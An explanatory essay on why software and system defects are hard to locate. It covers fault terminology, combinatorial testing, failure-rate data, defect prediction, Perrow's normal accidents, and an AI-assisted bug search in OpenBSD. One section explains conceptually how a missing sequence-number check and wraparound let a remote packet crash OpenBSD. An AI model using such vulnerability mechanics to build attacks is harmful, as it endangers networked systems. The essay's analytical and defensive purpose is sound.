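# Why defects in complex systems are hard to locate

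## What is a defect, and what does it mean to find one?

A defect, or fault, is a flaw that can make a system behave wrongly under some conditions. Most large systems have defects. The makers of an operating system or of an aircraft's control software can be almost certain that the product they are about to release has flaws, and they may even have a rough idea how many. But they don't know where the flaws are, or they would repair them. Software engineers have studied this problem for decades, mostly in programs that people write line by line. It also arises in language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

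People use "bug" for several different things, and the recall of a ventilator, a machine that moves air into a patient's lungs, shows why it helps to separate them. Wallace and Kuhn's *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* covers medical devices that manufacturers recalled in the United States between 1983 and 1997 because of software problems, none of which had caused a death or serious injury. One was the ventilator. Its maker reported that it could fail if an operator set the altitude to 0 metres and the total flow to less than 2.2 litres per minute.

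The defect is whatever is wrong in the ventilator's software. It is there from the day the maker installs the program, even if nobody ever uses the machine. The trigger is the set of conditions under which the defect produces a failure, in this case an altitude setting of 0 together with a flow under 2.2. A failure is a single occasion on which the machine behaves wrongly. One defect can cause thousands of failures, or none if nobody ever chooses those settings. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise defines a fault as something that may result in "zero or more failures". Because neither setting does any harm without the other, the ventilator's defect is an interaction fault, meaning a defect that only a combination of two or more conditions triggers.

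A trigger can be the internal state of the system, the data it is processing, an operator's action, the surroundings, or any mixture of these, according to *trigger* (2015) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary of engineering terms. One drug pump in the recall files went wrong only when 31 days had elapsed and other conditions were met. A defect is dormant while its trigger is absent, and it can become dormant again. If a nurse turns the ventilator's flow up to 3 litres, the machine works properly again, but the defect is still there.

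(The word "error" is best avoided here. Kuhn and his co-authors use it for a programmer's mistake, whereas Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, use it for a wrong internal state that a fault has produced and that may or may not reach the outside as a failure.)

### Two kinds of position

"Where is the defect?" can mean which part of the system contains it or which inputs trigger it. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn illustrates the ventilator's problem with a few lines of invented code. The real code is unknown, as Wallace and Kuhn had no access to the manufacturers. The invented program first checks the altitude setting. If the altitude is 0, it checks the flow, and if the flow is under 2.2, it runs faulty code. The table shows what this program does with four pairs of settings, with 500 metres and 5 litres standing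 in for "any other value".

| Altitude (metres) | Flow (litres per minute) | What the program runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | the faulty passage | failure |
| 0 | 5 | the sound passage beside it | correct |
| 500 | 1 | a separate part for other altitudes | correct |
| 500 | 5 | a separate part for other altitudes | correct |

The defect has a location in the system's parts, which is the faulty passage of code, and a location among the inputs, which is a region on a chart of altitude against flow. Someone can know one without knowing the other. The recall notice gives the settings but doesn't identify the faulty code. A programmer who notices the faulty passage while reading the code still has to work backwards through every earlier check to learn which settings lead there, which is easy with two checks and can be very hard with thousands.

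A defect's position in the code is also less definite than it sounds. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) points out that programmers usually identify "the fault" by what they changed to make the failure go away, and that countless other changes would have had the same effect. The ventilator's maker might have rewritten the faulty passage, corrected an earlier calculation that fed it bad numbers, or added a check that stops the operator from choosing those two settings together. Each repair suggests a different location for the flaw. When the programmer left something out, there may be no wrong line to point to. Frankl and her colleagues prefer the term "failure region" to "fault", meaning a set of failing inputs that some change to the program removes exactly.

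They go further than most engineers would, and in their own calculations they assume that every tester makes the same repair in response to a given failure, which lets them treat failure regions as fixed features of the program. But the underlying point holds. Given a clear specification, whether a certain input makes a program fail is a matter of fact, but which part is to blame is partly a judgement. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge this by defining a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

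So "finding a defect" can mean different things. In the weakest sense, it means detecting a fault, which Electropedia's *fault detection* (2015) describes as an event by which the presence of a fault becomes apparent. If a ventilator stops once and no one can work out why, a fault has still been detected in this sense. Learning what triggered the stop takes more work, and learning the cause may take even more.

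### Tests, and what they cover

A test consists of an input, a run of the system on that input, and a judgement of the output. For a simple program, the input is a single set of values. When earlier events affect the result, as with the pump and its 31 days, Frankl and colleagues count the entire sequence since the last reset as one input. The same definition then covers both cases, but the number of possible inputs becomes enormous.

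The test oracle is whatever judges whether a system's output is correct. For the ventilator, it could be a technician with a flow meter who compares the air delivered with the air requested. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei consider the oracle the most glaring difficulty in testing, because a thousand test inputs are of little use to someone who does not know the correct output for each. The simplest oracle checks only for crashes. It would have missed the defect in another device in the recall files, which kept running when an operator set a carbon dioxide alarm above its upper limit but did not sound the alarm. A stricter method is to write conditions into the program that must hold as it runs, so that the program detects violations itself. The NIST guide reports that this exposed 80 to 90 per cent of errors on smart cards.

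Coverage is the share of a system that a set of tests has exercised, and it too depends on which kind of position is meant. Code coverage is the share of the program's statements or branches that ran. Combination coverage is the share of possible combinations of input values that the tests included. NIST treats these as separate measurements because measuring code coverage requires running the program, while combination coverage can be calculated beforehand from the list of tests.

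Take the two middle rows of the table as a test set. Between them they include both altitudes and both flows, so every individual value has had its turn. They include only two of the four pairs, though, and the ventilator passes. In Kuhn's sketch a check of code coverage would also raise the alarm, because the faulty passage never ran. That is a convenience of the sketch. Had the programmer put both settings into one formula that gives a wrong answer only when both are low, every line would run in every test and code coverage would be complete with the defect untouched. (For most of the failures that researchers have managed to classify, one or two conditions were enough, as Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, found.)

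### Why a defect is not simply easy or hard to find

How often a defect causes trouble depends on how people use the system. The usage distribution, which Frankl and colleagues call the operational profile, gives the probability *Q*(*t*) that each possible input *t* will be the next to occur in real use. The sum of *Q*(*t*) over all the inputs that fail is the probability that the next use is a failure. With identical ventilator software, a ward at sea level that treats infants might choose the two fatal settings every day, while a hospital in the mountains that treats adults might never choose them.

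Discoverability is how likely a given amount of a given kind of search is to reveal a defect. Suppose the bad combination comes up once in 10,000 uses, and a tester draws inputs at random from the usage distribution. If each test has a chance *d* of hitting the defect, the chance of missing it in *T* independent tests is (1 − *d*)<sup>*T*</sup>. With *d* at 1 in 10,000, a thousand tests miss it about 90 per cent of the time. A second tester, who believes that programs break at their limits, tests the four combinations of lowest or highest altitude with lowest or highest flow. One of these tests will hit the defect if the lowest altitude on the dial is 0 and the lowest flow is under 2.2.

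If the defect were instead at an altitude of 1,340 metres and a flow of about 6 litres, the second tester's method would never find it, however often she repeated it. Staff at a hospital at that altitude could find it in a morning. It therefore makes no sense to ask how well hidden a defect is without specifying the kind of search.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) defines, for every possible fault *i* and every search procedure *A*, the probability that one application of *A* fails to find *i*. This probability can vary from fault to fault. Suppose a program contains one of two defects, each equally likely, and *A* misses the first 10 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent of the time, so that it misses half on average. Two independent applications of *A* miss 41 per cent of the time (the average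 of 0.1² and 0.9²), rather than the 25 per cent you would get by squaring the average, because a defect that survives the first application is probably the one *A* is bad at finding. A procedure *B* with the opposite strengths also misses half on its own, but *A* followed by *B* misses only 9 per cent of the time, whichever defect is present.

The calculation assumes that the two searches succeed or fail independently for any given defect. Its figures are made up, but the general result doesn't depend on them. Repeating one method always does worse than you would predict by multiplying its average miss rates, unless every defect is equally hard for it to find, and Littlewood and colleagues think no real method meets that condition. A long, fruitless search with one method is therefore weaker evidence that a defect is absent than its length might suggest.

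### Language models

A language model is a program that continues text. To build one, developers gather a very large body of writing and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then set up a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an automatic procedure runs stretches of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Further training on examples of good answers, or on scores for the model's own answers, turns the model into an assistant. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed. The model takes the user's text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, and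 the process repeats until the answer is complete.

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. This affects what it means for a defect to have a position, and randomness in the system's outputs also changes what a test can show. Frankl and colleagues assume a program that always gives the same result for the same input, but a language model may answer a question properly ninety-nine times and dangerously the hundredth. The chance that a single query produces a particular behaviour is called that behaviour's elicitation probability, and one good answer is weak evidence about it.

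### Testing, auditing and monitoring

People look for defects in three main ways. One is testing, in which someone decides beforehand which inputs to try and what will count as a right answer. Most testing takes place before release. Frankl and colleagues distinguish two purposes for it. Debug testing tries the inputs most likely to cause failures, so that programmers can fix the defects behind them. Operational testing samples inputs as they will occur in use, to measure how reliable the system is. Debug testing may help programmers remove many defects without giving them a sound estimate of how often the product will fail for customers.

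An audit is an investigation of a system for unwanted properties that nobody has specified in advance. An auditor who receives the ventilator has to find out whether anything is wrong with it, without a list of settings to try. She might read the manual, take the casing off or interview the programmers. Her level of access matters a great deal, because black-box access lets her observe only inputs and outputs, while white-box access also lets her see the internal workings, which in a language model are the weights and the intermediate results of its calculations. Audits can take place before or after release.

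Monitoring means watching a system in use for signs of failure. The inputs come from real users, so nobody has to guess what users will do. However, a monitor detects a failure only after it has happened, possibly to a patient. Monitoring also needs an oracle, a way to tell whether the system's behavior is correct, as much as testing does. A hospital that records only whether its ventilators are running will not notice one that is running but delivering too little air.

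None of these methods can show that no defects remain. Bertolino and Strigini note in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that testing cannot prove a program free of faults unless it is exhaustive. Yet engineers make confident statements about faults they have not found. Avižienis and colleagues list fault forecasting, which includes estimating how many faults are present, as separate from fault removal. Such an estimate can give good reason to believe that defects exist without showing where they are, so it may not help a programmer who wants to know which line to change or a doctor who wants to know which settings to avoid.

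## Why can defects be expected but not placed?

In a system of 100 components, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a defect, the chance that all 100 are sound is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. At least one defect is therefore 99.4 per cent likely, and on average there will be five. Yet the best guess about any one component is that it is sound, because that is 95 per cent likely. An engineer could have good reason to approve each component and still be almost certain that she had approved at least one with a defect.

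An engineer can forecast the total number of defects in a product from the average rate in earlier products of the same sort. To predict where the defects are, she needs some fact that distinguishes one component from another, and even the exact total doesn't provide one. If five defects are distributed among 100 components, with no more than one in each, there are 75,287,520 possible arrangements, and knowing the total gives her no reason to prefer one over another.

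(The 99.4 per cent depends on the defects being independent. If the only danger were a flaw in a shared tool that had a 5 per cent chance of spoiling all 100 components at once, the average would still be five defects, but the chance of having any at all would be just 5 per cent.)

Facts that distinguish components usually change the odds of a defect without showing which components have one. Suppose she learns that 20 of the components are more complicated than the rest, and that each of them has a 15 per cent chance of a defect, while the other 80 have a 2.5 per cent chance each. She still expects five defects in total, three of them among the complicated 20, so she knows where to look first. But each of those 20 is still 85 per cent likely to be sound. Software researchers have spent decades looking for facts like this, and their better results resemble this example.

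### Most defects hardly ever cause a failure

Some defects cause trouble far more often than others. Edward Adams of IBM published the classic figures in 1984. He examined every failure report on nine of the company's most widely used software products over several years and traced each to its origin, as Cobb and Mills recount in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (1990). The table gives their averages over the nine products, treating each repair as one defect.

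| Average use before the defect causes a failure (years) | Share of defects (%) | Share of the failures a user sees (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4 | 0.8 |
| 1,580 | 28.2 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 18.7 | 4.4 |
| 158 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| 50 | 5.2 | 12.3 |
| 15.8 | 2.5 | 18.7 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 23.7 |
| 1.58 | 0.4 | 30.0 |

A third of the defects were so rare that each would cause a failure for a single user only once every 5,000 years, on average. Those in the bottom row of the table caused failures over 3,000 times as often. The proportions hardly varied between products, and the rarest class made up between 31.2 and 34.3 per cent of the defects in each. IBM could learn of such rare defects because it had so many customers. With 5,000 installations, somebody runs into a given 5,000-year defect about once a year. The table omits defects that nobody had run into, so it probably understates the number of rare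 ones.

Suppose a product contains 1,000 defects in these proportions. A user would see about eight failures a year, and 14 of the defects would cause more than half of them. The 616 rarest defects would together cause one failure roughly every four years, although the average wait for any particular one of them is at least 1,580 years.

Cobb and Mills conclude that testers should draw their inputs from the usage distribution, because such tests first find the defects that cause frequent failures. They calculate that the next repair found this way lengthens the average time between failures 21 times as much as the next repair from coverage testing. The exact figure calls for some caution, because the calculation assumes that coverage testing is as likely to find a defect that causes a failure once every 5,000 years on average as one that does so every 1.58 years, and because Cobb and Mills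 were promoting a development method built around usage testing.

Adams asked when customers should install repairs for defects that had not yet troubled them. A repair can introduce a new defect, and according to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most failures to earlier repairs. If a repair removes a defect that causes a failure once every 5,000 years, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing one that causes a failure every five years, the user gains nothing on average. Adams found that most of the benefit of installing repairs in advance came from a small number of defects that cause frequent failures and tend to be discovered early. For most defects discovered later, a typical customer does better to install the repair only after the defect causes a problem.

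The evidence is old and thin. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls Adams's data set tiny, but also one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had this information because it charged by machine use. Adams's rates don't measure how much harm each failure does. They also describe ordinary users, whereas an attacker who knows the trigger of a 5,000-year defect can set it off at any time.

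### Do the worst modules stay the worst?

Defects tend to cluster, which ought to make them easier to place. In *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, Fenton and Ohlsson (2000) studied two successive releases of a telephone switching system. They randomly sampled new or modified modules (self-contained parts of the program), 140 from one release and 246 from the other. In both releases, a fifth of the modules contained about 60 per cent of the faults that testers found before release. The faults found after release were even more concentrated. A tenth of the modules contained all of them in one release and 80 per cent in the other.

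Fenton and Ohlsson found that most of the faults discovered before release were in modules where none were found afterwards, contrary to what a manager would naturally expect. These modules accounted for 93 per cent of the pre-release faults in one release and 77 per cent in the other.

Fenton and Neil (1999) suggest in *Software metrics* that testing effort might explain this. Suppose two modules start with 20 faults each. Testers spend a month on one and find 18, then spend an afternoon on the other and find three. The first module looks six times worse, but it ships with two faults left and the second ships with 17. Fenton and Neil had no data on testing effort, so they could not check this explanation. They still concluded that a high density of known faults before release more likely indicates thorough testing than poor quality.

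Two later studies got different results. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson, 2007) repeated the study on three telecommunications projects, and *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic, 2013) repeated it on five releases of another telephone system. Modules with no faults after release contained only 13 to 36 per cent of the pre-release faults in the 2007 study, and 2 to 26 per cent in the 2013 one. In these projects, modules with many faults before release usually had faults after release too.

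The teams' different definitions of "after release" can't explain the disagreement. Fenton and Ohlsson included the first year of operation, Andersson and Runeson the first months, and Galinac Grbac and colleagues only the site tests just before operation. Counting for longer can only reduce the number of modules that appear clean, yet the study that counted longest had the highest percentages.

Galinac Grbac and colleagues also describe a project, studied earlier by Wu and others, in which the 38 per cent of modules that looked least troublesome in testing produced 94 per cent of the faults in the field. The same developers' next project did not repeat the pattern. Wu's team attributed the difference to how much reviewing and testing each project had received, which fits Fenton and Neil's suggestion. A count of past faults is hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly people looked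 for them.

### What defect predictors can point to

Researchers in defect prediction try to do better by combining many measurements. They train a statistical model on parts of a program whose faults are already known, then use it to rank other parts by how much they resemble the faulty ones. *Predicting fault-prone software modules in telephone switches*, an early study of 130 modules, used a model based only on design documents, before anyone had written the code. The 20 per cent of modules it ranked highest contained 47 per cent of the faults. A perfect ranking would have captured 60 per cent, and a random choice about 20 per cent.

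It is less clear which measurements of code help predict defects. Length alone is a poor guide. In the five releases that Galinac Grbac and colleagues studied, the correlation between a module's length and its number of faults ranged from 0.06 to 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. *Retrospective* (2025) quotes an old objection that measures of code are often just a proxy for its length. This does not rule out useful prediction, since the 2007 predictors that the paper looks back on did much better than the baselines of their day.

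Researchers have reported much higher scores for newer models, but *From Illusion to Insight* (Hesamolhokama, Rohani and colleagues, 2025) calls much of that progress an illusion. Predictors are usually trained on one release of a program and scored on the next. Often more than 80 per cent of the files appear in both, and most keep their old label of faulty or sound. If 950 of 1,000 files keep their label, a model that simply repeats the old labels will be right 95 per cent of the time but miss every file that has just become faulty. When Hesamolhokama and colleagues separately scored the files whose status had changed, traditional models did badly. A system in which several language-model agents debated each change was better at catching newly introduced defects.

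Much of the field now tries to predict which individual changes to a program will cause trouble, because a warning about a whole file comes late and leaves programmers with a lot of code to read. In earlier large studies, the size and complexity of a change were the strongest signals, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026). *KG-Commit* (2026) describes two difficulties. Predictors get worse over time, as the kinds of change that introduce defects shift. Researchers also usually label the training examples by tracing each repair back to the change that probably made it necessary, so a change counts as good if nobody has found its defect yet. The models therefore learn from the defects that people have found.

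Meta uses a predictor to decide which code changes to hold back for extra checks. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 2 in 1,000 changes at Meta cause an outage, and that holding back the 10 per cent its language model scores as riskiest catches over 40 per cent of the outages. Out of 10,000 changes, Meta would hold back 1,000 and catch about eight of the 20 or so that would cause outages. The other 992 or so held back would be harmless, and about 12 outages would still come from the 9,000 changes it let through. A change in the riskiest tenth is about four times as likely as an average one to cause an outage, but it is still more than 99 per cent likely to be harmless.

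Liu and colleagues also tried to show programmers which parts of a change were risky, by highlighting the two blocks of code that the model weighted most heavily when scoring it. The lines that experts blamed for real outages fell within these blocks 53.85 per cent of the time, and a programmer had to read about 26 per cent of the changed lines. That is useful, and roughly twice what you would expect from highlighting a quarter of the lines at random. But these changes were already known to be faulty, and a programmer who looks at a newly flagged change does not know whether it contains a defect.

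### Accidents that people can expect but not describe

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow made a related argument about dangerous technologies. He was concerned less with single defects than with several small failures that coincide. A system has what he called interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It has tight coupling when one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack and few chances to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can usually wait. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are bound to happen eventually, however hard people try to prevent them.

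The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 was his leading example. After a pump stopped, a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, and a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. Other readings suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. A safety engineer could have listed each of these problems beforehand, but listing the combination would have been much harder, because even 100 parts that can go wrong make 161,700 possible sets of three. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact too.

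A group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, answered by studying air traffic control, naval aircraft carriers and nuclear power stations, which ought to have had such accidents but had mostly avoided them. The group attributed the good records of these "high-reliability organisations", as they became known, to habits such as constant training and overlapping checks. If the group is right, people can catch small failures before they combine, even when nobody has foreseen the combination. But disasters of this sort are rare anyway, so a few decades without one could mean that an organisation is very safe, or that it is moderately dangerous and has been lucky.

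Another objection to Perrow is that many famous accidents had clear warnings. Engineers had found that hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. On the night before *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, some of them argued against launching in such cold weather. They had located both the defective part and the trigger, but managers went ahead with the launch.

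Perrow defined a normal accident as one that happens although everyone is trying very hard to be safe, which excludes accidents where people ignored a warning. That seems fair, but it means the theory covers fewer accidents. In the excluded cases, some people knew where the defect was but could not get others to act. Hindsight does make warnings look clearer than they were, because investigators seldom count the ones that came to nothing. Even so, *Challenger* is a poor example of a defect that nobody could locate.

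### Searching without knowing where to look

Someone who expects defects but can't place them can still search for them, if each attempt is cheap enough. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic described using a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search for bugs in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). The researchers first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants might get a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet or checks users' identities might get a 5.

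The researchers then started many separate runs, each focused on a different file, beginning with the highest-rated. In a typical run, the model read the code, guessed at possible flaws and ran the software to check them. It finished with either a bug report or a statement that it had found nothing. A final run checked whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network by sending an unusual combination of values. Ordinary traffic never contains those values, so the usage testing that Cobb and Mills recommend would have had practically no chance of finding the flaw. The ratings instead directed the search towards code that an attacker can reach, whether or not ordinary use makes it fail.

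The run that found this flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues point out that the figure makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Realistically, a buyer would have had to pay for the whole search, with no guarantee of finding the flaw. If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, another thousand runs would all miss it about 37 per cent of the time.

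## How do untested combinations hide faults?

The OpenBSD flaw lasted 27 years because nobody had tried the combination of values that exposes it. Testers can't try every combination. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a device with 20 inputs, each with 10 possible values, which makes 10<sup>20</sup> combinations. A computer running a million tests a second would need about three million years to test them all, and most budgets cover only a few hundred tests. Each additional input with 10 values multiplies the total by ten.

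The task is far smaller if a fault depends on only two of the 20 inputs, because the other 18 can then have any values. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, so there are only 19,000 two-way combinations to try. Whether testing is feasible therefore depends on how many conditions it takes to trigger a typical fault.

### How many conditions does a failure need?

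Kuhn and colleagues used records of real failures to count how many conditions together triggered each one. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two.

They first used the medical-device recalls that included the ventilator. Only 109 of the 342 recall reports had enough detail to count the conditions behind the fault. According to Wallace and Kuhn, many of the others gave the cause only as "software error". Testing every pair of settings would have detected 97 per cent of the 109 faults, and the remaining three needed more than two conditions. The drug pump with the 31-day problem needed four, the most of any device. A patient had to have received a dose on demand, 31 days had to have passed, the pump's time setting had to be unchanged, and the battery had to be charged.

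The second set of records covers 194 bugs in the Mozilla web browser and 171 in the Apache web server (a program that sends out web pages), both open-source projects. Kuhn and Reilly (2002) examined them in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*. In one reported browser bug, a window stayed blank until the user typed a search term. They counted this as a bug with a single condition, opening the window. The table shows the share of bugs that a given number of conditions was enough to trigger.

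| Conditions | Browser bugs (%) | Server bugs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6 | 41.7 |
| 2 or fewer | 76.1 | 70.3 |
| 3 or fewer | 95.0 | 89.3 |
| 4 or fewer | 97.2 | 96.4 |
| 5 or fewer | 99.4 | 96.4 |
| 6 or fewer | 100 | 100 |

The counts are rough. People who reported server bugs often listed all their configuration settings, most of which may have had nothing to do with the failure, so some bugs recorded with six conditions may have needed only one or two. The browser counts could be too low, since a single user action may set several conditions inside the program.

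Kuhn and colleagues then added 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data, which was still in development. The pattern was similar, and no failure in any of the collections required more than six conditions. Some well-known failures required only one condition. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because its horizontal velocity was higher than the Ariane 4's, which caused a number conversion in the software to fail. A zero in one database field disabled the USS *Yorktown*, an American warship.

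One or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. If every fault in a program needs at most four conditions to trigger it, a tester who tries every combination of four values will trigger the same faults as one who tries every possible input.

### Packing combinations into tests

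A single test of the 20-input device sets all 20 inputs, so it tries 190 pairs at once. A covering array is a list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two inputs (or any three, or any four) at least once, in as few tests as its designer can manage. Three on-off switches have eight possible combinations, but four tests cover every pair of settings.

| Test | Switch A | Switch B | Switch C |
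|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of off and on, so a fault that needs only A on and B off will show up in test 3. But no test has all three switches on, so the tests will miss a fault that needs all three on.

The reduction in tests grows with the number of inputs. Ten switches have 1,024 combinations, and *Combinatorial Software Testing* by Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) gives a set of 13 tests that covers every combination of any three switches. For the device with 20 inputs, covering all pairs requires at least 100 tests, and one tool covers them in 180. Covering all groups of four requires at least 10,000 tests, and in practice about 20,000. At one test a minute, 180 tests take three hours and 20,000 take two weeks. Covering all groups of six would require at least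 a million tests, which would take nearly two years even with an automatic test oracle to judge the results.

*Combinatorial Software Testing* also reports a trial at six companies. In each of ten projects, one small team chose its tests in its usual way and another used a tool that covered all pairs. The teams using the tool found 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13 per cent more in total, and missed none that the other teams found. The co-author who conducted the trial runs a company that sells such a tool, so an independent replication would be useful.

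### Only the failures that people found

All the counts of conditions come from failures that somebody noticed, reported and managed to describe. The browser sample was even narrower because it contained only critical bugs that developers had already fixed. Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge that people may have been finding the easier bugs.

Bug reports could badly underrepresent faults that need many conditions. Suppose a program has 20 faults. Ten cause a failure only when two conditions hold together, and the other ten need six. If each condition holds in a tenth of all uses, independently of the others, a two-condition fault causes a failure once in 100 uses on average, and a six-condition fault once in a million. After 10,000 uses, people will almost certainly have run into all ten of the simpler faults, and there is a 90 per cent chance that they will have run into none of the others. Anyone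 who looked at their bug reports would conclude that two conditions are enough to trigger any fault.

There is some evidence against such a large distortion. If testers remove the simple faults first, the faults that survive until release should need more conditions to trigger them. Kuhn and colleagues expected this, but they found that faults in medical devices already on the market needed fewer conditions than faults in the NASA system, which was still in development. However, the devices were mostly smaller and simpler than the NASA system, so the comparison is not conclusive.

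Better evidence comes from programs small enough to test exhaustively, because an exhaustive test doesn't depend on what users happen to run into. NIST reports that in several studies, arrays covering all groups of four to six values found every fault that exhaustive testing had found. But this comparison is only possible for programs that can be tested exhaustively, and large programs may contain kinds of faults that small ones don't. NIST says the method can't guarantee finding every defect.

 

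### Values that don't fit into groups

The device with 10 values per input is a simplification, because real inputs such as flow, time or temperature vary continuously. A tester has to divide them into groups and choose one value to represent each group. Suppose a tester of the ventilator treats every flow under 5 litres a minute as "low" and represents it with 3 litres a minute. She can cover every pair of groups, including altitude 0 with low flow, and still miss the fault, which occurs only when the flow is under 2.2 litres a minute. Kuhn and colleagues therefore call such testing "pseudoexhaustive".

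NASA faced this problem with the Remote Agent, which in May 1999 became the first artificially intelligent agent to control one of its spacecraft. The agent's planner worked out a schedule of activities for the Deep Space 1 probe. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how testers reduced the planner's inputs to 20 parameters. For parameters with very many possible values, they chose a few by intuition, often a high, a middle and a low one. They then ran one set of tests that covered all pairs, and another that changed one value at a time.

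Together these tests found 88 per cent of the known bugs that made the planner produce a wrong plan or no plan in time, but only about half of the known bugs in its interfaces and its engine (the planning program itself). Other tests and chance discoveries during development revealed the rest. The tests that changed one value at a time found 104 of the 129 bugs that the two sets found between them, so covering pairs added only 25.

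One bug that the pair tests missed depended on three durations: the time the ion engine took to start, the time until the next session of navigation photographs, and the time the spacecraft needed to turn towards its first asteroid. The bug occurred exactly when these durations satisfied a certain equation. Tests using high, middle and low values for each duration might never satisfy that equation, even if they covered every three-way combination of those values.

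Some of the chosen ranges were wrong as well. The testers assumed that turns lasted at most 20 minutes, but Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, report that real turns could take over an hour. New mission constraints led the Remote Agent team to shorten the planned experiment from six days to two. This removed the slack between activities, which was not one of the 20 parameters, and the planner began to fail in new ways.

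A covering array also leaves out the order and timing of events. On the second day of the experiment, the Remote Agent failed to switch off the engine as planned. The fault was in its executive, the part that carried out the plans. Two processes ran in parallel, and if the wrong one got ahead, each would wait for ever for a signal from the other. Nayak and colleagues say that this never happened in thousands of earlier races between the two on the ground. Testers could have repeated the same inputs many more times without seeing the failure, because it depended on timing.

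### Two harmless flaws in OpenBSD

Grouping would probably have failed for the OpenBSD flaw too. When one computer sends data to another over the internet, it numbers the bytes, and the receiver reports which stretches have arrived. When OpenBSD is the sender, it keeps a list of gaps, which are stretches the receiver has not yet confirmed. If a new report covers a gap, OpenBSD deletes it from the list. If the report reveals a new gap beyond everything confirmed so far, OpenBSD attaches the new gap to the last one on the list.

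Carlini and colleagues describe two flaws in this process. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible, but didn't check the start. The missing check is usually harmless, because a report that bytes −5 to 10 have arrived has the same effect as one for bytes 1 to 10.

The second flaw was in the step that attaches a new gap to the list. If a report deletes the only gap on the list and then requires a new one, there is nothing to attach it to, and the machine crashes. This also looks harmless, because no ordinary starting number can meet the conditions for both steps. To delete the gap, the reported stretch must start at or before the beginning of the gap. To require a new gap, it must start after the highest byte confirmed so far, which lies beyond the existing gap.

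But these numbers eventually run out and start again from zero, like the hours on a clock. On a clock, "before" and "after" depend on the shorter way round, so 11 o'clock comes before 1 o'clock. Suppose the gap is at 1, the highest confirmed byte is at 3, and a report starts at 8. Going forward from 8 to 1 takes five hours, and so does going from 3 to 8, so 8 is both before 1 and after 3, which makes the impossible condition true.

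Genuine reports never cause this, because the numbers in use at any moment are close together on the dial. A start as far away as 8 gets through only because the check is missing, so the first flaw lets in a number that triggers the second.

OpenBSD (2026) released a patch on 25 March that adds a check for each flaw. The system now ignores a report that starts too early, and it checks that a last gap exists before attaching another. Either check would have prevented this crash, so neither flaw can be singled out as the defect. According to a comment in the old code, the last gap always existed. heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9* points out that the repair took three lines of code and questions whether the bug was as dramatic as Anthropic's announcement made it seem.

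The trigger has roughly three conditions: a single gap on the list, an end that passes the check, and a start in the wrong part of the dial. That is well within the range NIST found. But a tester who divided the starting numbers into "too early", "plausible" and "too late" might well have chosen −5 to represent "too early", and −5 does not trigger the fault.

### Combinations in machine learning

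Covering arrays are easy to apply to machine learning when a list of settings already exists. *FairSense* (2025) uses them to choose which configurations of a machine-learning system to simulate, since simulating every configuration would take too long. To apply them to a neural network's inputs, researchers first have to decide what to combine. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes one method that combines the states of the network's neurons and another that combines the labels an image can have.

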